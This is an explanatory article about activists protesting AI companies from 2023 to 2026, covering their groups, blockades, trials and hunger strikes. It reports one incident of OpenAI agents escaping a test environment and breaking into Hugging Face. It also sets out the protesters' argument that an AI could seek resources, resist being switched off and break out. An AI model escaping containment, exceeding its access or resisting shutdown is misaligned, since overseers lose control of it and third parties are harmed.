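# Direct-action protest against AI companies by outside activists

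## Who the protesters are and what they want

Since 2023, outside activists have protested at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An outside activist is a protester who is not an employee, director or contractor of the company being protested, so a researcher who resigns and then joins a rally counts as one. Most of the activists want a halt to work on superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most of the protests involve only banners and speeches, but a few activists have sat down in front of the doors, chained them shut, or gone on hunger strike outside.

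The protesters' case for alarm starts with how companies make AI systems, which is by training them on large amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Nobody has a reliable way to check what the finished system will try to do. Katja Grace, a Berkeley protester, told reporters in November 2026 that "we can't tell what the AIs want" and that giving them more power is therefore dangerous (KTVU, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). A system with a goal its makers did not intend would still have a use for money, computers and influence, because those help with almost any goal, and it would have a reason to keep people from switching it off. Its makers can correct a system weaker than they are, but the activists think a far stronger one could kill everyone, and that nobody would get a second try. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, said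 of such a system that "it'll break out once, and then it's game over" (Marketplace, *Only in San Francisco*, 2026).

The activists also think the companies are hurrying towards this point. Their main worry is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over its direction and now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, described to KTVU a swarm of AIs that write code, run experiments, share the results and then train and deploy new kinds of AI. He said the companies plan to automate that whole process. Anthropic has written that RSI is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", a line that KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) quotes. Anthropic also concedes in its investor prospectus that it would not be safe to let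 AI systems design their successors without supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Defenders of the work answer that if one lab or country stops, another will carry on, possibly one with a worse human rights record. The activists see that as a race, which is why so many of them ask for a treaty.

Many people who share some of the worry reject parts of this argument. Callender spoke at a picnic in October 2026, in a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, told him there that safety is an engineering problem and that better cybersecurity would help a lot, though she too favoured international cooperation to slow the race. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* casts doubt on the remedy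 because training a model needs only a data centre with the right hardware, which makes it hard to detect from outside, and because the dispute between the United States and China over chips suggests little interest in joint control.

### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, the oldest of the groups, in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. Its name echoes an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is now PauseAI's largest single funder, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. By October 2026 PauseAI was a confederation of groups in 17 countries and was growing in response to bad news about AI. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that superintelligent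 AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the first event and reached 681 in the week of the second, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

Much of PauseAI's work takes place away from street protests. PauseAI UK describes two days of training for organisers in Brussels in February 2026, followed by a public conference in the European Parliament. Speakers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Brando Benifei, a chief architect of the EU's AI Act. Under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, protesters accept responsibility for obeying the law and promise to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their own rights or safety. PauseAI also tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy", because outsiders often dismiss their concerns as crazy.

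PauseAI US is a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, who lives in Berkeley, has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. Her group lobbies Congress and demonstrates on Capitol Hill, which she described to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means". This is still an outsider's strategy, whereas for years most people who worried about AI argued for caution from jobs in the labs, government or think tanks. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, thinks that approach trusts the companies too much. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that the climate movement had learned decades ago not to let industry set the narrative, and that some of his colleagues still sort AI companies into good and bad ones even though all of them are in the same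 race. The insiders' results include the UK's AI Security Institute and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter had long protested for other causes. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks over climate change outside the offices of a Florida mayor, then spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he and Kirchner bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they were pushing for illegal civil disobedience.

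The two organisations differ in their demands as well as their methods. PauseAI wants an international pause in developing the most advanced systems and would leave existing models alone. Stop AI wants a permanent ban. One of its protesters argued in KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* that the companies should never build a smarter-than-human system because they cannot prove it would stay safe forever.

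In April 2026, Stop AI said that it had removed both founders the year before and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence. Reichstadter still took part in the group's sit-in outside Anthropic in November 2026, where he spoke through a megaphone and told reporters that he was a co-founder.

### From permitted march to occupation

Direct action is protest that interferes with its target or imposes hardship on the protester, unlike petitions, lobbying or permitted marches. Civil disobedience is a narrower idea, meaning open, nonviolent, deliberate law-breaking that aims to change a law or policy, usually by people who accept the penalty. Sitting in a company's doorway until the police come is both, but fasting on a public pavement is direct action that may break no law.

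The tactics range roughly from mild to severe. The mildest is a march whose organisers talk to the police beforehand. A picket, the next step up, is a standing protest outside a building that people can still enter and leave. Callender spent more than a month demonstrating in front of OpenAI before he turned to harsher methods. Hunger strikers put their own health at risk, while a blockade disrupts the company by closing the entrance. Protesters normally start to commit offences such as trespass at the blockade stage. An occupation, in which protesters enter a building and refuse to leave, goes further than the sit-ins at the doors of OpenAI and Anthropic.

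Some actions are harder to classify. Pull the Plug, a British group that started around the turn of 2026 and had about 300 members by that autumn, openly advocates direct action. In one case, its members walked into a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was addressing an industry dinner, unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out. The protest disrupted the dinner but did the company little harm.

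An organisation that asks people to break the law takes on a duty of care towards them. Amnesty International's *Civil Disobedience Toolkit* (2024) offers guidance on meeting that duty and on limiting the legal, financial and reputational risks. PauseAI avoids most of this responsibility and risk through its rule against illegal action, while Stop AI has chosen to accept both.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

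- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter, which asks all AI labs to pause the training of advanced systems. More than 1,100 people sign, by the count that Thubron (2025) gives in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*.
- **23 May 2023.** PauseAI holds its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The date comes from PauseAI's own list.
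- **February 2024.** Protesters gather at OpenAI, in an action that PauseAI lists among its own.
- **2024.** Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI, and police begin to arrest its members at blockades.
- **22 February 2025.** Stop AI members sit down at OpenAI's doors, and police arrest three people for trespassing.
- **September 2025.** Reichstadter fasts outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, fasts outside Google DeepMind in London.
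- **Late February 2026.** PauseAI and Pull the Plug march together in London.
- **March 2026.** Stop the AI Race, a new group that Trazzi founded, marches in San Francisco.
- **10 April 2026.** An attacker throws a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemn it.
- **June 2026.** Wynd Kaufmyn, the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, receives a two-week jail sentence for the February 2025 blockade, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.
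- **17 September 2026.** About two dozen people rally outside Dreamforce, a large software conference, as Torrez (2026) reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.
- **October 2026.** Activists rally outside OpenAI as part of a nationwide protest that KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covers.
- **14 November 2026.** Stop the AI Race holds rallies in some twenty cities.
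- **19 November 2026.** Anthropic's shares begin trading. Protesters gather in San Francisco and New York.
- **23 November 2026.** Callender begins a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He reaches his tenth day on 2 December, when Pho (2026) publishes *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

### The lawful marches and how big they were

Crowd estimates for these events vary by source. The London march of February 2026 passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google and ended in an assembly, where people discussed their fears in small groups. About 300 people attended at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 across the whole day. Both figures are well above the few dozen at a PauseAI protest in the city the summer before. PauseAI's British branch marched again that November and drew "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's *London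 protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

The March 2026 protest in San Francisco went from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI. Its central demand was that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly commit to pausing development. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* puts the crowd at nearly 200, and Trazzi claimed it was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a small crowd of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Elmore, who gave a speech, and Reichstadter both attended the lawful march despite their disagreement over blockades.

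The march of 14 November was the group's fourth demonstration since March. Trazzi's marchers wanted Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet days later at a summit in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. News agency figures in La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* put attendance at about 150 in San Francisco and, according to the organiser, about 100 in Paris. Middlebrook (2026), in *Protest calls for AI treaty*, counted "more than 100" in San Francisco and described a two-mile route, a hired brass band and a papier-mâché handshake in American and Chinese colours. The marchers' demands varied. One volunteer spoke of a treaty to "pace the frontier", which is much softer than a ban. Gregory John Ward, PauseAI's Bay Area coordinator, said he personally would go beyond his organisation's position and withdraw some models already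 on the market.

More than 100 people protested at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares were listed, by KQED's count. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which relays a Guardian report, puts the crowd at about three dozen at 11 a.m., so it probably grew. The first rally was lawful, and several speakers, including Coxon and Kokotajlo, had worked in the industry. Signs read "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and "RSI - Really stupid idea", according to Africanews' *US*. Coxon said the goal was to stop RSI, and that it made no difference whether people bought the shares. At noon a second group, from Stop AI, sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and released them with citations.

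### Other reasons to protest

On the same day about 30 people stood outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York with flags that read "STOP TECH OLIGARCHS" and "FREEZE AI: END ICE, END WAR". ICE is the American immigration enforcement agency. Their complaints were about surveillance cameras, the use of AI by immigration officers and police, and the environment. Anthropic could satisfy many of these protesters' demands without satisfying Coxon, who would still have reason to protest if the company ended every government contract but continued RSI. The New York protesters would likewise still object if it gave up RSI but sold its existing models to ICE.

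Campaigners against data centres overlap with both camps. Mark Schlosberg of Food and Water Watch, an environmental group, spoke at the 14 November march about polluted waterways, lost jobs and an unwanted superintelligence. He proposed a moratorium on building data centres. If it held, it would slow AI development, because training depends on data centres, so activists worried about extinction can back it too. Other allies have less in common. A musician at the London march wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI, which would not in itself limit how powerful the systems become. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion who also helped to set up Pull the Plug, told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that the two camps need not compete.

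The mix of concerns about AI makes it harder to measure what the protests have achieved. A poll respondent who wants AI slowed down may be worried about her job, her electricity bill or human extinction, and a question about "slowing AI" counts all three together. News coverage also blurs the differences. After the March protest in San Francisco, AI-generated articles ran an image of a dense crowd around a woman with a megaphone, in front of a banner that read "SAVE OUR JOBS". Transformer's reporter described the real signs, including one that read "IT'S SMART ENOUGH" and another expressing a wish that the companies' chips would shatter.

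## Blocking OpenAI's doors, and the trial that followed

Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI after PauseAI refused to allow illegal protest. On 12 September 2024 its members blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street in San Francisco. On 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance to 575 Florida Street, another office that OpenAI partly rented. These dates come from Stop AI's invitation to the trial of Kirchner and Reichstadter, which was due to begin on 6 January 2025, though the group expected a delay until late that month. The group did not say there how many people took part, how many the police arrested or how long the entrance stayed shut. The blockade of 22 February 2025 is much better documented. Reporters watched it, and prosecutors later took the case to trial.

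### Getting arrested on purpose

Stop AI's members wanted the police to arrest them. Before the October sit-in, one of the group's organisers explained why in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who worry about AI. The post reproduces the group's press release with the organiser's comments. Protesters planned to sit down at the Florida Street gate at noon, let the police take them away, and return after each release until a court jailed them to await trial. At the trial they would plead the necessity defence, arguing that they had to break the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The organiser noted that climate activists had tried this defence with mixed results.

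A trial, unlike a sit-in, would let the activists put OpenAI's conduct on the public record, because witnesses testify under oath and defendants can ask the court to summon people who would otherwise decline to answer questions. They also hoped to win. The colleague predicted that an acquittal might let them block AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content". The organiser expected only that they could keep blocking OpenAI's entrances until the company stopped causing harm.

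The organiser and the colleague also disagreed about whether blockades could stop AI development. The colleague thought that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser thought that a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, but that stopping the technology would take many other communities, each working to restrict its data, labour, uses or hardware. The sit-ins might help to recruit them. In a 2023 poll, 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI. The organiser doubted that most of them felt strongly about it, since clicking an answer takes little effort, but hoped the sit-ins would show them that they could act too.

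A forum reader who had once clerked for an appeals court doubted the legal part of the plan. Prosecutors usually find it easier to release peaceful protesters than to try them, so the group might never get a trial. An acquittal would not bind other courts, because trial courts do not generally set precedent and prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal to the higher courts that do. Even a favourable precedent would only rule out criminal convictions. The police or OpenAI's guards could still carry protesters away, and the company could sue them for damages. The reader acknowledged that an acquittal might still lead a prosecutor to drop the next case or another judge to reason the same way.

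The organiser conceded much of this, agreeing that police were releasing the protesters at that point, but said it would be surprising if this continued as the barricades went on. The organiser had also been sceptical about precedent, and had not thought of a civil suit. A suit might be a serious risk or another chance to present evidence against OpenAI in public, and Kirchner had no money to lose anyway. The organiser also believed the Florida Street gate opened onto the public pavement, which would mean the protesters were not on private property.

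### The chained door

Stop AI advertised the event of 22 February 2025 as "a legal protest" at 1455 Third Street, from 2 to 4 p.m. on a Saturday. The invitation asked people to demand that OpenAI close and that the FBI investigate the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. On the event page, 72 people said they would come. About 35 did, according to *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* in Golden Gate Xpress, San Francisco State University's student newspaper.

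The group had also said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest that afternoon by sitting down in front of the doors, KTVU reported. Five did so. Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it, while Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that a company trying to build something that could kill everyone should not exist. KQED recorded Reichstadter already making his legal argument as he locked the door, claiming "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat.

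OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but the protesters refused. Officers warned them about trespassing charges, which can bring six months in jail or a $1,000 fine, and then arrested three of the five, one at a time. Reporters named Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Derek Allen among those detained. Stop AI (2025) later listed Allen as a co-founder. Police cut the chain with bolt cutters and gave the protesters citations.

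None of these accounts gives the length of the blockade, but police ended it the same day. It probably kept nobody from working, because the offices were closed on Saturdays, according to KQED.

Prosecutors and activists agree on nearly all of these events. The defendants admitted to KQED that they had prevented business at OpenAI, although the office was closed. The two sides disagree about who was in danger. The activists believed the danger came from the work done at OpenAI. Brooke Jenkins, the District Attorney, said that the eventual verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end. She did not identify the danger in her statement or mention that it was a Saturday. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, which drew on her statement, also omits the day of the week. Jenkins may have been thinking of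 the risk that a chained door could trap someone in a fire.

At least one news report differs from the accounts of KQED and the prosecutors, who both describe a chain on the door in February 2025 and people sitting in front of it. In *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, a short November 2025 item for the radio station KALW, Levy wrote that three members had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors the year before to stop employees from going to work, which would put the incident in 2024.

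### Summoning Sam Altman

The charges against Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn moved slowly through the courts, and for most of 2025 few people outside the group took notice. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office, which was representing the defendants, climbed on to the stage of a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify, during his public conversation with the Golden State Warriors coach Steve Kerr. Stop AI claimed responsibility on social media and announced that a jury of ordinary people would consider for the first time whether AI might cause human extinction.

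The subpoena of Altman was the plan's biggest success. He had said that the worst outcome of advanced AI could be "lights out for all of us", and the group wanted him to repeat or explain that under oath. The group couldn't force him to attend a debate, but members who faced criminal charges for blocking a door could call him as a witness. Reichstadter told KQED that Altman was subpoenaed because of the blockades.

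Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena in December. Kirchner, who had just broken with the group and disappeared, missed the November hearing, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. The court moved the trial to 5 December.

On 3 December Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI's headquarters, and he went back the next day. Police arrested him because a judge had ordered him to stay off the premises, and on 5 December he was still in the county jail without bond. The trial moved again, to 29 January 2026. The organiser had written in October 2024 that members would repeat their blockades until a court jailed them before trial, and fourteen months later that had happened to one of them.

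### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn went on trial alone in 2026. She was 68 and had taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a demonstration about Palestine, and she had already served short spells in jail over nuclear disarmament and foreign wars. In November, as KQED reported, she had told a press conference that AI might plausibly wipe out humanity in one to three years, and asked her listeners what they would do if they believed that.

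Kaufmyn's supporters held a press conference on the steps of City Hall an hour before she was due in court. About 20 members of Stop AI came, and Gazetteer SF, which published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, was the only news outlet that sent anyone. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, since the court had ordered her to appear only the Thursday before. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. Kaufmyn thought the trial would last about ten days if the judge allowed that defence and less if he did not, and she still hoped to subpoena Altman a second time. She faced up to a year in jail and guessed she would get about 30 days.

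The jury did hear from one leading AI scientist, Stuart Russell. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that he testified for the defence and argued that anyone developing increasingly capable AI should have to provide rigorous safety guarantees. Stop AI therefore got part of what it wanted from a trial, because twelve jurors heard him explain the risk.

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour counts, the San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026. The counts were interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The word "riot" overstates what happened, since that section of the penal code also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning, and nobody reported violence on 22 February. Kaufmyn said that Russell's testimony had led her to expect a different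 result, and that the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans".

Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business-interference count because of problems under the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly. He may have relied on the exemption for constitutionally protected activity in California's statute on interfering with a business. Several later news reports, including Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, still list the count among her convictions. If Mishaan is right, three convictions remain. The dismissal was a minor win for the defence, because the surviving trespass count also depends on an intent to interfere with the business.

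Begert sentenced her to 14 days, of which she expected to serve seven because each day in custody counts as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and she had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. The stay-away order probably covers the pavement a few feet from the door, where the police had invited her to continue protesting in 2025. Mishaan said she would challenge it.

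Kaufmyn surrendered on Friday 14 August 2026. Sheriff's deputies handcuffed her while supporters gathered outside the courthouse, according to NDTV, citing the Guardian. The supporters described her as the first person to go to jail over a protest against AI. That is true only of a sentence after conviction, since Reichstadter had been in the same county's jail the previous December. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who also runs Evitable, a non-profit loosely affiliated with Stop AI, suggested that she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk".

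The outcomes for the other two defendants, Reichstadter and Kirchner, are less clear. In February 2026 Morgan found Reichstadter still awaiting trial over the February 2025 protest and Kirchner still missing. Gazetteer SF described Kaufmyn that summer as the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, so neither man's case had reached a jury by then. Reichstadter was free before her trial and spoke on the steps of City Hall. Reports of her conviction and jail term do not mention a plea, a dismissal or a trial date for either man, and both cases may still be open.

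The forum reader's objections were partly right. The reader had thought prosecutors would likely release everyone. They did convict one person of four misdemeanours, but it took more than fifteen months. A reporter watched police arrest Allen, but KQED did not name Allen among the defendants. Police also cited and released the four people they arrested outside Anthropic in November 2026. The point about precedent never came up, because the defence lost. OpenAI hardly needed a civil suit, because the criminal court's stay-away orders kept Reichstadter and Kaufmyn off its property at public expense.

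### Was the blockade necessary?

Necessity is a real defence in California, and people without political motives use it too. Someone might break into a cabin to escape a blizzard, or drive without a licence to get a dying relative to hospital. A judge first decides whether there is enough evidence to put the defence to the jury. The defendant must then show that each part of it is more likely true than not. The state's standard jury instruction requires that:

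- the defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
- she actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
- a reasonable person in her position would have believed so too;
- she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

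Kaufmyn easily meets some of these. She did not help create advanced AI, and her sincerity is hard to doubt, since she risked a year in jail and said beforehand that she was willing to serve it. The blockade put few people at risk, apart from anyone who might have needed to leave by the locked door.

The emergency is much harder to establish. Kaufmyn spoke of one to three years, and Allen predicted, as police led him to their van, that AI would destroy humanity "within a few years". Courts normally take an emergency to be a danger that will arrive before anyone else can deal with it, and three years gives a legislature time to act. Reichstadter answered that the companies are pushing people towards the edge of a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is". His argument has some merit, because if AI systems could pass a point of no return without visible warning, waiting until the danger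 is obvious would mean waiting too long. But the same argument would excuse a blockade on any day, so the emergency requirement would no longer rule anything out.

Stop AI had also undercut its own case with contradictory statements that a prosecutor could have quoted. Its invitation to the February protest cited Altman's prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most mental work, would arrive in 2025. But the organiser who explained the blockades on the forum in October 2024 had written that "AGI in a year" made no sense, because such a system would first have to learn to cope with a large and messy world.

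The activists could instead point to harms that are already happening. The organiser had planned from the start for members to testify about these, and in a call from jail to Democracy Now! Kaufmyn blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. Present harms make it easier to argue that there was an emergency, but they make the rest of the defence harder, because legislatures and courts regularly deal with surveillance and unemployment, and it is difficult to see how padlocking a closed office would have prevented a suicide.

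The police offer is the biggest obstacle to arguing that the protesters had no legal alternative. They could have warned the public lawfully from the pavement a few feet away. Protesting there would not have stopped OpenAI's work, but the lock did not stop it either. They could also have tried to persuade legislators. Connor Leahy, who lobbies for a ban on superintelligence as US executive director of the advocacy group ControlAI, appeared on the same programme as Kaufmyn and said that most people he meets in Congress have not heard about the danger. That suggests lobbying had barely begun. After her conviction, Kaufmyn decided to try to persuade the city's supervisors because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

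A lawsuit does look like a weak alternative. As AI executives warn more often that their technology could threaten humanity, people have begun to ask whether anyone can sue to prevent a disaster before it occurs. The headline of *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, an article in the legal trade publication Law360, gives lawyers' answer as "Not So Fast". If no court will hear a case until the harm has happened, a person who expects extinction cannot usefully sue. That strengthens the activists' argument a little, but Kaufmyn had to show that she had no adequate legal option at all.

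Federal judges have been stricter still with protesters. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), activists had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest American aid to El Salvador. The federal appeals court for the western states held that necessity cannot excuse indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law they don't object to in order to protest something else. One reason was that such protesters can always ask Congress to change the policy. California's state courts do not have to follow that decision, but Kaufmyn's protest was indirect in this sense, because she had no objection to the law of trespass.

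Russell could help most on the question of what a reasonable person would believe. He could tell jurors that serious scientists fear advanced AI. By August 2026, more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter warning that its abilities might outrun human control, and Kaufmyn said that she was starting to feel vindicated. But the jury had to consider what a reasonable person would have believed in February 2025, and that person also had to think that chaining the door was necessary to reduce the risk. Someone could accept all of Russell's testimony and still conclude that the chain made no difference. The group's press release had not helped to show that its beliefs about the risk were reasonable either. It put the probability that AGI would cause extinction above 99%, and another forum reader objected that only a fringe, even among people worried about AI, believed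 that figure.

Krueger and IBTimes UK both say that the jury rejected the necessity defence, so the judge seems to have let jurors consider it. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody outside the jury knows which part of the defence failed to persuade them.

Activists often cite a 2018 Boston case as evidence that the necessity defence can succeed. Thirteen people had blocked construction of a gas pipeline in West Roxbury. After hearing them explain that climate change had left them no choice, a judge found them not responsible by reason of necessity. Campaigners celebrated a historic acquittal, but that overstates the result, because prosecutors had reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, roughly the level of a traffic ticket, before the hearing. The defendants no longer risked a conviction, and they never got the jury trial with expert witnesses that they had prepared for. The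 ruling did not bind any other court, even in Massachusetts. Kaufmyn's case was a more severe test of the defence, since she faced jail and had both a jury and an expert, and she lost.

### The Washington lobby

Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, different activists occupied the building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that more than 30 student activists entered the lobby of the Gallup Building on the afternoon of 10 August 2026, unfurled a large banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held up signs such as "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry and divided them among three police stations.

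The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, organised the occupation. In a statement, they described it as one of many protests that month, in more than 20 states, calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Raya Gupta, a student organiser, said that her generation had no guarantee of jobs or clean drinking water, or of any political power while technology companies kept buying elections, but she did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

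The students were objecting to OpenAI's influence over politicians, so occupying the office where the company lobbies them made the point whether or not it stopped anyone's work. Their demand was easier to meet than Stop AI's, because a politician could meet it by refusing the industry's money, while a permanent global ban needs many governments to agree. The students also brought more people. Police arrested more than four times as many of them as they had arrested protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025.

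### What a few people can stop

A weekday blockade of OpenAI's office would have inconvenienced staff, but it would not have interrupted a training run. Training takes place on computers in data centres, often far from the office, and engineers can work from home or use another door. To interrupt training, protesters would have to reach the data centres, as the press release proposed, where the organiser expected private land and security guards.

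Even one office door is hard to keep blocked. If the police need two hours to clear it, which is how long the occupation in Washington lasted, keeping it shut for an eight-hour day would take four shifts of five people, and most of those twenty would end the day under arrest. About twenty people came to Stop AI's press conference when Kaufmyn's trial began, so closing one entrance for a day would have taken nearly all of them.

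Repeating the blockade increases the risk of jail, because each arrest can bring a stay-away order, and a protester who ignores the order can be jailed before trial, as Reichstadter was. The organiser had treated pretrial jail as a step towards the courtroom, but in a group this small it also removes the people most willing to sit in doorways. A movement with thousands of volunteers could replace them and might fill the jails, which has sometimes forced authorities to negotiate, but Stop AI was far smaller than that.

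A handful of people can still impose smaller burdens. The blockades took up the time of police, prosecutors and a jury, and Altman had to pay lawyers to avoid testifying. They also put Russell in front of a jury and led to the theatre subpoena, which got far more attention than any sit-in. That publicity did not necessarily change anyone's mind. In the summer of 2026, Gazetteer SF wrote that Stop AI had "struggled to gain traction" in San Francisco, even as public anger about data centres grew.

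The court orders against Reichstadter and Kaufmyn covered OpenAI's premises. Stop AI's next sit-in outside an AI company's doors was at Anthropic, in November 2026.

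## Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025, while awaiting trial over the chained door at OpenAI, Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he gave the lobby's security guard a letter for Dario Amodei that day, asking for a meeting about the dangers of AI. He said he would fast until Amodei agreed.

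He stopped after 30 days without getting the meeting. Morgan quotes a closing statement in which he accused the companies of a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race and accused governments of protecting that conspiracy. In the lines Morgan quotes, he does not explain why he ended the strike when he did.

Michaël Trazzi, then 29, began his own strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 5 September, according to the culture magazine Dazed. On 11 September he wrote on X that he had fainted, that two doctors had recommended he stop, and that his strike was over. Accounts of how long he fasted conflict, but by these dates it was six days, or seven counting both the first and the last. The strike at DeepMind continued after he stopped because a second man, Denys Sheremet, stayed.

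Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi a day or two after the strike began. He was still fasting on Saturday 13 September, when he and Reichstadter encouraged each other on a video call that a reporter watched. The London strike was over by the time Reichstadter finished his (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*). A supporter in India reportedly fasted too, although The San Francisco Standard counted only three strikers in mid-September.

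Going without food for weeks can kill or do lasting damage to the heart and other organs, and shorter fasts are dangerous as well. Trazzi wrote during his strike that what he and the others were doing seemed "relatively safe" given its length so far, but he fainted within days. He also wrote that medics near the DeepMind office had offered to help in an emergency.

### Stop now, or stop if everyone else does

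Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and have Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Anthropic could not have met the first demand without closing most of its business, but the meeting he had asked for would have taken perhaps an hour of Amodei's time.

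Trazzi asked for a conditional pause. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models (the most advanced ones) if the other major companies also stopped. People could easily mistake this for a demand to stop immediately, and his placard, which read "Google stop the AI race", did not mention the condition. The San Francisco Standard wrongly described Reichstadter as also asking for a conditional halt, although none of his three demands was conditional.

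A conditional pause is much easier for DeepMind to agree to than an unconditional one. If DeepMind stopped alone, it would lose customers and researchers to its rivals, who would carry on with the work that worries Trazzi. If everyone stopped together, no company would fall behind the others. As long as one major company refused, DeepMind's promise would require almost nothing of it. Its lawyers might object, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and its investors might dislike the promise. Those problems are small compared with abandoning its main research programme.

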